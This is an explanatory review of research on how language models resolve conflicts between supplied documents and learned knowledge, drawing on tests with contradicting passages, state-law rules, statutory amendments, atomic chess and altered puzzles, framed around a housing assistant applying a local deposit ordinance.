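The 96% figure is right for ChatGPT on PopQA questions. When shown two passages supporting a rival answer, ChatGPT kept its learned answer 3.7% of the time, excluding a few "uncertain" responses. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%. On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the small open model Vicuna-7B kept its answer 44.9% of the time.

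The 47% is harder to match to the original paper, where results vary widely between tests. The main model there, a version of Google's T5 trained on Natural Questions, had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on questions from its own training set and 1.5% on questions whose answers had not appeared in that set. The ratio on familiar questions also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. An average of 47% is possible, but it would depend heavily on which tests were included.

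Xie and colleagues tested the most likely explanation by trying entity substitution on the newer models in their study. One altered sentence said that London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The models often kept their learned answers when given such edited text, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but rarely did so with freshly written passages. The quality of the text must therefore explain much of the clash. An edited passage still contains details that point to the original answer, and a capable model can detect them.

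High rates of following the contradicting passage don't show that the models were gullible. Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had first answered wrongly, and for those questions the contradicting passage gave the correct answer. ChatGPT got about as many PopQA questions wrong as right.

### A rough model of the contest

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use Bayes' rule to work out which of two conflicting sources is more likely to be right. The odds depend on how often the supplied text is right in general, multiplied by the evidence in the particular case. The same arithmetic can roughly describe which answer a model will give. For the deposit question, let $O_0$ be the model's prior odds of answering 14 days rather than 30, and let $S$ be the strength of the text, meaning the factor by which the ordinance multiplies those odds:

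$$O = O_0 \times S, \qquad \log O = \log O_0 + \log S, \qquad p = \frac{O}{1 + O}$$

Here $O$ is the odds after reading and $p$ is the probability that the model answers 14 days. This is called a log-odds model because the logarithms add.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an ordinance has a strength of 1,000. If the prior odds are 1:50, the final odds are 1,000:50, or 20:1, and the model follows the ordinance 95% of the time. If the prior odds are 1:2,000, the final odds are 1:2, and the model follows the same, equally clear ordinance only 33% of the time.

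A stronger text would make this difference harder to detect. With a strength of 100,000, the two rates would be 99.95% and 98%, and a tester who asked a few hundred questions might well conclude that the prior had no effect.

Researchers have found attention heads inside the network that mainly carry memory and others that mainly carry context, which gives some support to this picture of two competing contributions. But the strength of a text depends on the prior, since the sentence about London is weak only because the model has already learned where the Washington Monument is.

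### One contradicting sentence, five recent models

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models, listed in the table below, on 450 PopQA questions. The questions fell into three groups of 150 by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. The study made 9,970 calls to the models, including 1,000 for the comparison of instructions described below.

Each model first answered a question without being given any text. It then got the same question after one sentence that gave a different answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). In a third version, the message also included a reminder of the model's earlier answer. In the last version, that answer appeared as the model's own turn in a conversation, and the next message introduced a new source that contradicted it.

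| Model | Correct with no text | Followed the sentence alone | Followed it after a reminder | Followed it after answering in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

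Four of the five models almost always accepted the sentence when it appeared alone. The models knew only about half of these facts, so the sentence often contradicted an error, which could have inflated the rates in the first column. That doesn't seem to have happened for the leading models. In the version with the reminder, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time when its own answer had been right and 98.3% when it had been wrong. For Claude, the rates were 93.2% and 95.4%. Only Llama was clearly less likely to follow the sentence when its own answer had been right (56.6%) than when it had been wrong (83.0%).

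Every model except Gemini was noticeably less likely to follow the sentence when it had already answered in the conversation than when the sentence came alone. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the last two columns to the structure of the conversation. However, the wording also changed, because only the last version said that a source disagreed. That warning may have caused part of the drop, and the study has no version that separates the two effects.

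Either way, this could easily happen in a housing assistant. A tenant might ask how long landlords usually have, hear "30 days", and only then mention her town. By the time the system fetches the town's ordinance, the input already contains the model's own statement of the usual rule.

In the cases outside that 53.4%, DeepSeek often gave neither answer instead of defending its own. Pham and Tran found a stronger form of this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions it could answer correctly without help. They gave it a set of database facts in which the relevant one was false and allowed it to use its own knowledge. It gave the right answer 12.0% of the time and a wrong one 19.9%, and declined to answer the rest. The model mostly stopped using what it knew when it saw the false text, but usually didn't give a wrong answer instead.

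### Better-known facts are harder to displace

Once the models had committed to an answer in conversation, they followed the text much less often when the subject was popular. From the least to the most popular group of questions, Claude's rate fell from 95.3% to 71.7%, GPT-5.5's from 94.6% to 71.0%, and Llama's from 84.6% to 53.8%.

Jeripity Venkata also fitted a logistic regression for each model, which relates the log-odds of following the sentence to the number of monthly page views, $v$:

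$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta \ln(v + 1)$$

The slope $\beta$ ranged from about −0.38 to −0.50. To see what −0.38 means, take a question on which a model follows the sentence 95% of the time, which is odds of 19:1. If the subject were a hundred times as popular, the log-odds would change by

$$-0.38 \times \ln 100 \approx -1.75$$

The odds would therefore be multiplied by $e^{-1.75}$, or about 0.17. That leaves odds of 3.3 to 1, so the model would follow the sentence about 77% of the time.

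A hundredfold rise in popularity divides the odds by about six. Priors seem to strengthen slowly as a fact becomes better known, although page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appeared in training. The effect was weak for Gemini, and it was no longer statistically significant when responses that gave neither answer were counted as a separate outcome.

When the sentence came alone, popularity hardly mattered except for Llama, whose rate fell from 94.7% to 72.0%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that these are different regimes, with the quality of the text deciding the outcome when the text stands alone and the strength of the prior mattering once the model's own answer is involved. The log-odds model offers a simpler explanation, in which the prior matters in both situations but a lone sentence is so strong that nearly every answer is at the ceiling. Testing weaker lone sentences, such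 as a hedged claim or a rumour, would help to decide between the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because, if the simpler one is right, a strong enough prior could override a lone text too.

### Confident models and implausible values

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured the prior more directly, using the probability a model assigned to its own answer before it saw any document. They used 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the supporting documents to varying degrees. For example, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names first slightly, then comically. Models adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own answer, and when the two answers were further apart.

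When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. Given the genuine document, it correctly switched to 30 mg. It also switched when the document gave a false figure of 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the false figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg. The model appears to have rejected figures outside a range of believable values.

A model whose default deposit limit is 30 days will probably accept a local limit of 14 days. It might treat a limit of 3 days as a misprint, even though an ordinance setting that limit would be just as binding. Models may therefore be most likely to fail to apply the local rules that differ most from the norm, which are also the rules where a wrong answer would mislead the tenant most.

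Wu and colleagues' results for genuine documents look more reassuring. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models kept their own answer only 4 to 7% of the time. When the document was wrong and the model had been right, GPT-4o still followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. These results don't show that models can tell a genuine ordinance from a false one, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be ones on which its prior is weak. A model asked about deposits, however, has a strong prior that is right for most places.

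### A second passage that agrees with the model

The most worrying results for a retrieval system come from tests with more than one passage. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its learned answer only 8.9% of the time when two passages contradicted it, but 65.4% of the time when one passage contradicted it and one agreed. When contradicting passages outnumbered agreeing ones by two to one, GPT-4 still kept its answer 50.3% of the time. For the most popular subjects, with one passage on each side, the rate was about 80%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

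A search for deposit rules could easily return both the town's ordinance and a general guide for tenants that mentions 30 days. Even if the guide is entirely accurate, it would give the model a passage that supports its prior.

A contradicting passage may have less influence when it is short. When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage to a bare statement of its answer and left the agreeing passage whole, ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer in 18.8% of cases, down from 56.7%. Shortening the agreeing passage instead made almost no difference. A short clause in an ordinance could be at a similar disadvantage beside a page of friendly explanation.

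These models date from 2023, and newer ones are probably better at weighing passages. But Sun and colleagues found that the much later GPT-5.2 still had difficulty with conflicting passages. They gave it one passage that agreed with its learned answer and one that plausibly contradicted it, and expected it to report both answers. It scored 59.7 out of 100.

### How the task changes which source wins

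In most of these tests, the researcher decides in advance that the model ought to follow the text. Sun and colleagues kept the conflict the same and varied the task. They asked models to copy a sentence from a passage, to answer only from the passage, to answer only from their own knowledge, or to report both accounts. The contradicting passages were either plausible or absurd. For example, a plausible alternative cause of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, was the planet's gravity, and an absurd one was a dance party.

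Copying was easy even when the passage contradicted what the model knew, but the other tasks were harder. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its learned answer. When it had to answer only from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an absurd one. So in both tasks, the model used the source it was supposed to ignore.

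Jeripity Venkata's comparison of instructions on 100 of the PopQA questions seems to contradict this. When told to use only the document, all five models followed its false sentence every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude followed the sentence 7.6% of the time and Gemini 11.8%. Gemini had followed the false sentence in nearly every other version of the test, so it must have been doing so by default rather than because it was unable to resist. The open models obeyed the instruction to use their own knowledge less well. Llama still followed the sentence 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%.

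The two sets of tests differed in ways that could explain the gap. Jeripity Venkata's instruction to rely on memory warned that the document might contain errors, which made the false sentence easier to dismiss. Models could follow the instruction to rely on the document by repeating a name. Sun and colleagues gave their models whole passages, from which the models often had to infer the answer, and asked for an explanation before the final choice. If the need for inference explains the gap, then perfect obedience on a question that needs only a name is weak evidence of obedience on a question that needs an inference, even when the instruction is equally clear.

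Instructions also show a limit of the log-odds model. When a user asks for the document's answer instead of the AI model's own, the question changes, but the sentence in the document is no more or less convincing. An operator who wants the ordinance followed therefore has good reason to make clear that the question is about the ordinance.

### Longer documents and professional knowledge

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues used full documents on health, psychology and economics, which are closer to an ordinance than a one-sentence film credit is. In one case, a young man has a stab wound to the chest, and the correct next step is to drain fluid from around the heart. The false document, formatted as an encyclopedia article with references, recommends draining the space around the lungs.

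The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. All of them reliably knew the correct answers but usually chose the documents' false ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the correct answer most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew, and models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The exception was an older benchmark, FaithEval, whose documents contain openly absurd claims that the models mostly rejected.

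On this evidence, a recent model given one clear, believable statement will usually follow it, even when it contradicts a fact the model has learned well. It is no longer true that language models in general ignore what they read. If a housing assistant is given the 14-day ordinance and still answers 30 days, the cause is more likely to be an earlier answer, a second passage or an odd-looking number than a general tendency to disregard documents.

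*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would report the claims of official-looking documents as written. A Claude Sonnet model did so for 66.7% of the documents that contradicted its prior knowledge, 32.3 percentage points less than for documents that agreed with it. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rate for contradicting documents fell to 10.3%, often because it treated them as parody or a thought experiment. It also treated some true claims as suspect because they were surprising, and many local exceptions are surprising in the same way.

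### From false facts to valid exceptions

Nearly all of these tests use false statements. A model has better reason to resist those than a valid ordinance, so the tests may overstate how often models would fail to apply a local rule. They may also understate it, because models have probably learned general legal rules far more firmly than the name of a film's director. PopQA focuses heavily on directors, authors and genres, and models may know even facts about its most popular subjects less firmly than a rule repeated in thousands of leases and guides.

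Some of the resistance in the three-regime study also came from statements that no sensible reader would accept. The study chose rival answers of the right type at random, so in one sentence the father of the American politician Rand Paul was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, first broadcast in 2008, to John Farrow, a director who had died decades earlier. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence, the effect of popularity shrank but did not disappear.

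One independent researcher did the study, and the paper contains at least one mistake. A passage on safety says that GPT-5.5, after committing to an answer, followed the contradicting text 94.6% of the time for the best-known facts. The results table gives 71.0% for those facts and 94.6% for the least-known ones. The scoring also relied on string matching, which can miss short surnames. These problems don't undermine the main finding that recent models readily accept a lone contradicting sentence, since Luo and colleagues found broad acceptance with different models and much longer texts. Someone else still needs to repeat the experiment to confirm the exact percentages, especially the size of the popularity effect.

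A larger difference between these questions and the tenant's case is that the model can answer most of the questions by picking out or repeating the answer in the text, but the date the tenant needs isn't in the ordinance.

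## State law as a test of whether models apply the rule in front of them

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, divides answering a legal question into several steps. Rule-recall means identifying the relevant rule, which may differ between California and New York. Rule-application means working out which facts matter under the rule and what they imply, and rule-conclusion means stating the outcome. If the ordinance is in the input, the model doesn't have to recall it, but it still has to apply it and state the outcome.

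A high score on a legal test doesn't show that a model applied the rule it was given. If most states share the rule, a model can often reach the right outcome by remembering similar cases. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, a study of tax law, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that contamination, meaning test material that also appears in the training data, can inflate scores. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) raises the same worry about experiments with everyday rules, such as a no-shoes rule meant to keep an apartment's floor clean. Models judged such cases much as people did, but the cases were on the open web before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had read.

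### An early test with practice guides

Colin Doyle of Loyola Law School and Aaron Tucker of the research organisation FAR.AI first approached the problem by giving models more help. Lawyers who face an unfamiliar local rule often consult a practice guide, a manual in which an expert explains how to practise one type of law in one jurisdiction. In *If You Give an LLM a Legal Practice Guide*, Doyle and Tucker (2024) added excerpts from such guides to models' prompts and asked questions that any lawyer with the same excerpt should get right.

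The excerpts tended to help, but models often still failed, even when the guide gave clear instructions for applying the law. Performance varied unpredictably between models and between areas of law, and no model was consistently the best. Splitting a question into smaller ones across several prompts sometimes improved the answers and sometimes made them much worse. When Doyle and Tucker repeated the experiments on o1 and o3-mini, then OpenAI's new reasoning models, they found no consistent improvement. They concluded that retrieval would not be enough to make models competent with detailed local rules.

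That conclusion is out of date as a forecast because the models it is based on are about two years old. The study also didn't establish why the models failed. They might have lost track of rules with many conditions, or they might have reverted to the rule that most states use. If long chains of reasoning had been the only problem, splitting the questions should have helped fairly reliably, and it didn't. But the study didn't vary how common the rule was, so the results can't show whether a more common rule interfered.

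### Three kinds of rule for the same facts

American states often resolve the same legal question differently. In their next experiment, *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker varied how common the rule was. They used majority rules (adopted by most states), minority rules (adopted by few), and invented rules (adopted by none).

The test covers three areas of law: damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements. Damages are the money a court awards for a loss. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it says, and courts exclude much of it. A noncompete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor after leaving a job.

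Doyle and Tucker's slides show that each prompt began with a fixed instruction to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, followed by one of the three rules and a short set of facts. They wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts in each area, or 24 to 36 in all, designing each set so that changing the rule changed the outcome.

Suppose an engineer signs a one-year noncompete agreement, leaves her firm after six years and joins a rival the next month. Most states enforce such an agreement if its terms are reasonable, so she is probably in breach. In a state that bans these agreements, she is free to take the job. Under an invented rule that enforces them only against employees with at least five years' service, she is in breach, but a colleague who left after three years would not be. A model that reads and applies the rule in its prompt should do about equally well with all three rules.

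The models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on invented ones. The abstract gives this order without accuracy figures, but the order is enough to support the main argument.

### The argument for interference

The argument runs from four premises:

1. The more states adopt a rule, the more often it appears in training data.
2. The facts are equally easy to resolve under each kind of rule.
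3. The rule was in the prompt, so the model did not have to remember it.
4. Models did worse on minority rules than on invented rules, which they can't have seen in training.

Models were least accurate on minority rules, even though the invented rules were less familiar, so unfamiliarity can't be the only thing that lowered accuracy. The other likely cause is the majority rule, which gives a different answer to the same question and which the model has read far more often. The invented rules serve the same purpose as the 23-day limit in the deposit test. Without them, the result would show only that models do better on common rules, which weak memory of the minority rules would explain just as well.

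There is a difficulty, though. An invented rule contradicts the majority rule too. If the majority rule interferes with one, it should also interfere with the other. Write a model's accuracy on a kind of rule as

$$A = b + f - i$$

where $b$ is its basic ability to apply a stated rule, $f$ is the help it gets from having seen the rule before and $i$ is the loss to a competing rule. For invented rules, $f$ is zero. Minority rules therefore come last only if

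$$i_{\text{minority}} - i_{\text{invented}} > f_{\text{minority}}$$

If $b$ is 80 points, a minority rule that gains 4 points from familiarity and loses 20 to competition scores 64, while an invented rule that loses 8 to competition scores 72. For minority rules to score lower than invented ones, the majority rule has to interfere more with minority rules, by a margin larger than the gain from familiarity.

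A model may be more likely to apply the majority rule by mistake when it is given a real minority rule than when it is given an invented one. Legal writers usually present a minority rule alongside the majority rule, often in the same sentence and in similar words, so a model that reads one may well recall the other. Zhang and colleagues found in their overshadowing experiments that longer shared wording increased errors. An invented rule has never appeared beside the majority rule, and it may look so odd that the model treats applying it as the purpose of the task. The state-law results don't directly support these explanations, and Doyle and Tucker write cautiously that uncommon rules "may experience interference" from more common ones.

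Research outside law makes interference more plausible. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes tests in which a premise changed one link in a small network of facts, and the answer required combining two links. Models often fell back on what they had learned and ignored the new premise. Others relied too heavily on the premise when they also needed their own knowledge. Both errors persisted across prompts and after fine-tuning. An assistant could make the second error by applying the ordinance's 14-day deposit limit to a deadline the ordinance doesn't mention.

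### How well the premises hold

Counting the states that follow a rule gives a rough estimate of how often the rule appears in training data. California's near-total ban on noncompete agreements is a minority rule, but about one American in nine lives in California, and the ban is famous because of the state's technology industry. Training data probably contains more about the ban than about the noncompete law of most states that follow the majority rule.

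If a minority rule is better known than the count of states suggests, unfamiliarity is an even weaker explanation for errors on it. But the majority rule should interfere less with a famous exception than with an obscure one, because suppression in the overshadowing experiments grew with the ratio of common statements to rare ones. If models did as badly with California's ban as with an obscure hearsay rule, competition between rules would seem a less likely cause, and something about how the rules were written would seem a more likely one.

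The premise most open to doubt is that the questions are equally easy. Doyle and Tucker used the same straightforward facts with different rules, so hard facts can't explain the order. But some rules are harder to apply than others. With noncompetes, this might favour the minority rule, because a flat ban is simpler to apply than a test of whether an agreement's length and reach are reasonable. In damages and hearsay, a minority rule may well have extra conditions or old-fashioned wording, whereas researchers can make an invented rule as simple as they like. That difference alone could put minority rules below invented ones, without any interference.

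Law students could answer the same questions with the rule in front of them. If they also did worst on the minority rules, those rules would simply be harder. Testers could also choose pairs of rules whose numbers are swapped in one place. Suppose most places allow 30 days to return a deposit and require 14 days' notice of an inspection, while one town allows 14 days for the deposit and requires 30 days' notice. If a model got both of the town's rules wrong, the numbers themselves could not be the difficulty, because the usual rules use the same ones.

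Doyle and Tucker supplied the rule by hand in a short prompt, so the model is unlikely to have overlooked it. This helps isolate how well the model applies a rule, but the result is weak evidence of how a whole retrieval system would perform. A real system has to find the rule first, and the law on a single question may be spread over several documents. *Place Matters* (2025) compared three models' answers to legal questions about different cities. Their answers on family law in Los Angeles often cited one statute, the California Family Code, while those for London cited several. Across all places, the three models cited the same specific provision only 8% of the time.

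The exam setting may also have pushed models towards the majority rule. Exam questions and sample answers in the United States tend to concern widely shared rules, so telling a model to answer like an exam candidate could make it more likely to apply them. An ordinance retrieved for a tenant has a title and section number, and the tenant's question usually names the town. These details might make a model more likely to follow the ordinance than an exam rule stated without them.

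If the majority rule is interfering, a model that goes wrong on a minority rule should give the outcome that the majority rule would produce. Ordinary slips should produce more scattered answers. As in the deposit test, this is easier to check when the answer is a date or a sum of money than when it is yes or no. Even a cluster of majority-rule answers would not be enough to establish prior override unless the model could also state the rule it had been given.

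Small samples also make the results noisy. With 10 sets of facts in one area, a single changed answer moves accuracy by 10 points. Suppose a model is tested on 30 sets of facts and gets 8 right only under the majority rule and 2 right only under the minority rule. That is a gap of 20 points, but 10 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. The gap between minority and invented rules is the one that matters, and it must be smaller than the gap between majority and minority rules. If all three kinds of rule were equally hard, they would still land in this order about one time in six. Testing more models doesn't fix this, because an awkwardly worded minority rule would lower accuracy for all of them.

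So the experiment gives good reason to suspect interference, but measuring how much it hurts performance would require more rules, matched for difficulty. Doyle and Tucker's conclusion about legal benchmarks is better supported. They conclude in their slides that benchmarks built on common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason about law. That follows from models doing better on majority rules, regardless of how the other two kinds of rule rank.

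### When a country changes its law

An amendment creates a similar contrast without anyone having to invent a rule. The old version may have been in force for decades, so it and commentary on it probably appear many times in a model's training data. If the new version took effect after training ended, the model has had little or no chance to learn it.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used German statutes in this way. In one question, a tenant receives notice to leave on 10 February 2025 and objects by email ten days later. The landlord says the objection is invalid without a handwritten signature. That was the rule until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that applies the old rule it learned will wrongly conclude that the objection is invalid.

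A language model wrote the questions from pairs of old and new provisions, covering civil, criminal, tax, building and commercial law. Legal experts then accepted 312 of the 697 questions. They rejected questions where both versions led to the same result, so an answer based on the wrong version should normally be wrong. In 115 of the questions, the applicable version took effect after the models' training data ended.

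Prior and colleagues asked these questions with and without the text of the law. When they supplied text, a program first read the date of the events from the question and removed every version of the law that wasn't in force on that date. The system then chose paragraphs either by vector search or by having the model pick from the statute's table of contents. In a separate condition, the models used ordinary web search. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome on questions that depended on a single provision.

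| Model | Version that applied | No text | Web search | Dated text, vector search | Dated text, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% | 44.2% |

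Without the text, the models' low scores on new law still overstate their ability, because many of the questions have two possible answers and guessing would get about half of those right. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but none of its answers earned full marks for legal reasoning. The prompt included instructions to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but it provided no texts. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

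Supplying the new text corrected most of these errors. Although the two models had learned a version of the law that gave the opposite result, they answered 83 to 87% of the 115 questions correctly, leaving 15 to 19 wrong answers.

The old version probably overrode the new one in no more than 13 to 17% of answers, the share that were wrong, because an override should nearly always have changed the outcome. The true rate may be much lower, since some of the errors must have come from faulty searches or misapplied rules. But only 70 to 75% of answers got full marks for applying the right version, so some right outcomes may have rested on muddled reasoning, and a limit of about 30% is safer. Under either limit, a local or recent rule seems to be of some use to a model that has learned a different one.

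The grading seems reliable enough for this purpose. Prior and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, score the answers, and a legal expert independently scored 192 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 on outcomes but 0.55 on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

Web search helped much less. DeepSeek received search results automatically, while the other models chose whether to search and what to look for. With search available, ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for applying the right version in only 16.5% of its answers about new law. Operators who assume that an assistant with web access will notice an amendment are taking a considerable risk.

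### When the older version applies

The other questions reverse the situation. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment in August 2017 gave police that power. A current model was probably trained on both versions and tends to apply the one now in force.

This case resembles a minority rule, because the model has seen the right rule but knows a competing one better. A version that took effect after training ended is more like an invented rule, because the model hasn't seen it. Scores with the text supplied loosely fit that comparison. They ranged from 83 to 87% when the new version applied and from 44 to 81% when the old one did, even though the models tested on old law were newer.

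This comparison is limited because both the models and the questions differ. ChatGPT-5.2, when given paragraphs chosen from the table of contents, missed 31 of 113 questions about old law. It declined to answer 15 times, so about half of its misses were probably refusals. DeepSeek may have scored low because it searched for the wrong statutes. Each model had to name the relevant statute before the system could fetch any text, so a model that named the wrong one would have received the wrong text.

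Questions that required several provisions, at least one of them in an older version, were only modestly harder for most models. Claude Opus 4.5, choosing paragraphs from the table of contents, got 78.6% of these outcomes right, compared with 81.4% for questions that required a single provision. The small difference is encouraging for ordinances that refer to other rules. Prior and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped substantially on a subset of the questions when they removed the date filter, so the models depended on the system to choose the right version.

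*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a model has to make that choice itself. China replaced several older statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021, but earlier law still governs many disputes that began before then. Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims from real cases decided between 2022 and 2024, and had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. The score is the number of provisions the model got right divided by the number that either it or the court named. If the court relied on two old provisions and a model named one correctly but gave the new version of the other, it would score 0.5.

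In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the older law did. Between 69 and 94% of the errors, weighted by case, were citations of the new code in place of the older law. Yet the models knew the law quite well. Given a single provision, they correctly identified which version it came from at least 88% of the time, and they also did well on questions about when each version applies. A hint about how the law applies over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from no more than 0.15 to about 0.50, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from under 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.13.

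These results also suggest that a model's default depends on more than how often it has read a rule. Some of the replaced statutes had been in force for about two decades, and courts had cited them in many judgments. The models still defaulted to the newer code, perhaps because recent sources present it as the law of China without qualification. The housing assistant could therefore default to either version of a rule after an amendment. If the town cut its limit from 30 days to 14 in January, a model might give 30 days to a tenant who left in March, or 14 days to one who left the previous November and is still entitled only to the old limit.

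## Invented rulebooks, altered games and changed puzzles

Some legal rules are harder to apply than others, so a model may do badly on a minority rule even if no other rule interferes. Differences in difficulty are easier to control for in games and puzzles, because the rules usually fit in a few sentences and a chess program or an answer key can be used to check responses. If models also revert to the familiar rules in games and puzzles, the problem isn't specific to law.

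### Chess with exploding captures

Atomic chess uses the board, pieces and notation of ordinary chess, but every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece, and any pieces other than pawns on the surrounding squares. A player who blows up the enemy king wins. A queen that takes an undefended rook in ordinary chess gains a rook and loses nothing, but in atomic chess the queen explodes too, so the capture can be a serious mistake.

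In 2026, Co and Konuganti gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the atomic rules and 200 positions from the chess site Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic games. They chose positions where the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. The models also played the same positions under ordinary rules.

The scoring, which Co and Konuganti describe in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, puts both games on one scale, the player's chance of winning. A move that cuts this chance from 60% to 45% loses 15 points. The main result is a ratio of average losses on identical positions:

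$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{mean loss under atomic rules}}{\text{mean loss under ordinary rules}}$$

The ratio ranged from 2.1 to 4.6. Giving the models more room to reason reduced their losses under atomic rules, but they still lost more than under ordinary rules.

A ratio doesn't show how badly the models played. If they lost an average of 4 points per move under ordinary rules, they lost between 8.4 and 18.4 under atomic rules, and if they lost 10, they lost between 21 and 46. The ratio would also be large if the best ordinary moves in these positions were easy to find, because the models would then lose very little under ordinary rules.

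### Playing a move the model has just refuted

The most striking evidence is in the models' written reasoning, where a model works out that the explosion from a capture would ruin its own position and then plays the capture anyway. Co and Konuganti call this an unpropagated refutation, because the model's conclusion about the move doesn't affect which move it plays.

In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti sorted the errors by the part of the game they affected. The models could often apply the explosion rule to a single capture, but they had more trouble using it to choose between moves, which requires tracking how explosions change the board and when they end the game. An assistant that can quote the ordinance could have similar trouble using it to calculate a date, check an exception and draft a letter.

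One reason to be careful with this finding is that a model may play a move it knows is poor because it thinks the alternatives are worse. A better move must have existed in these positions, since the familiar one was a severe blunder, but the model may not have found it.

The other is that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its choice. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers shifted one king or pawn in 25 chess puzzles. The model's move changed in 96% of the altered puzzles, while the move implied by its explanation changed in about 82%, so the explanations were evidently less sensitive to the board than the moves. A refutation in the text may therefore have had little to do with the choice that followed, although it still shows that the model could work out what the stated rule implied.

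### Could lack of practice explain the gap?

Models are trained on far more text about ordinary chess than about atomic chess, so they would probably play atomic chess worse even if habits from ordinary chess never interfered. The same is true of a strong chess player in a first game of atomic chess.

Models can follow unfamiliar game rules well enough to make legal moves. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* reports that a 270-million-parameter model trained only on standard chess consistently made legal moves in unfamiliar positions. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested twelve models on games with 50 generated rulebooks. For seven models, the software always found a legal action in the model's response, and the worst failure rate among the others was 0.33% of moves. GPT-5.4 failed on 13 of 11,021 moves. But a legal move can still be terrible,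 and lack of practice would affect the quality of a player's moves much more than their legality.

*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* reports that the gap is hidden when researchers use positions that weren't selected for conflict between the two games. This result fits both explanations. An unpractised model need not do worse everywhere, because many moves are good under both sets of rules. It could choose those from habit and look competent at atomic chess until it reached a position where the two games required different moves.

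The refuted moves fit interference from ordinary chess better than lack of practice. A beginner usually loses by missing a danger, but here the model had already identified the danger. As with the state-law questions, a stronger test would count how often the model's mistake was exactly the answer under the familiar rule, which here is the best move in ordinary chess. Testers could also measure lack of practice on its own by using positions where the best ordinary move is harmless under atomic rules but the best atomic move is hard to find.

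Interference and lack of practice probably both contribute to the gap. The ratio of 2.1 to 4.6 combines their effects, so it probably overstates the role of interference.

### Puzzles that models changed back

A year earlier, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, had found similar behaviour in models trained to reason at length before answering. They slightly altered well-known problems so that the answers changed. One was the puzzle about a breeding pair of rabbits whose numbers grow according to the Fibonacci sequence. In their version the rabbits were "permanently infertile", so the population should stay the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and solved the original puzzle.

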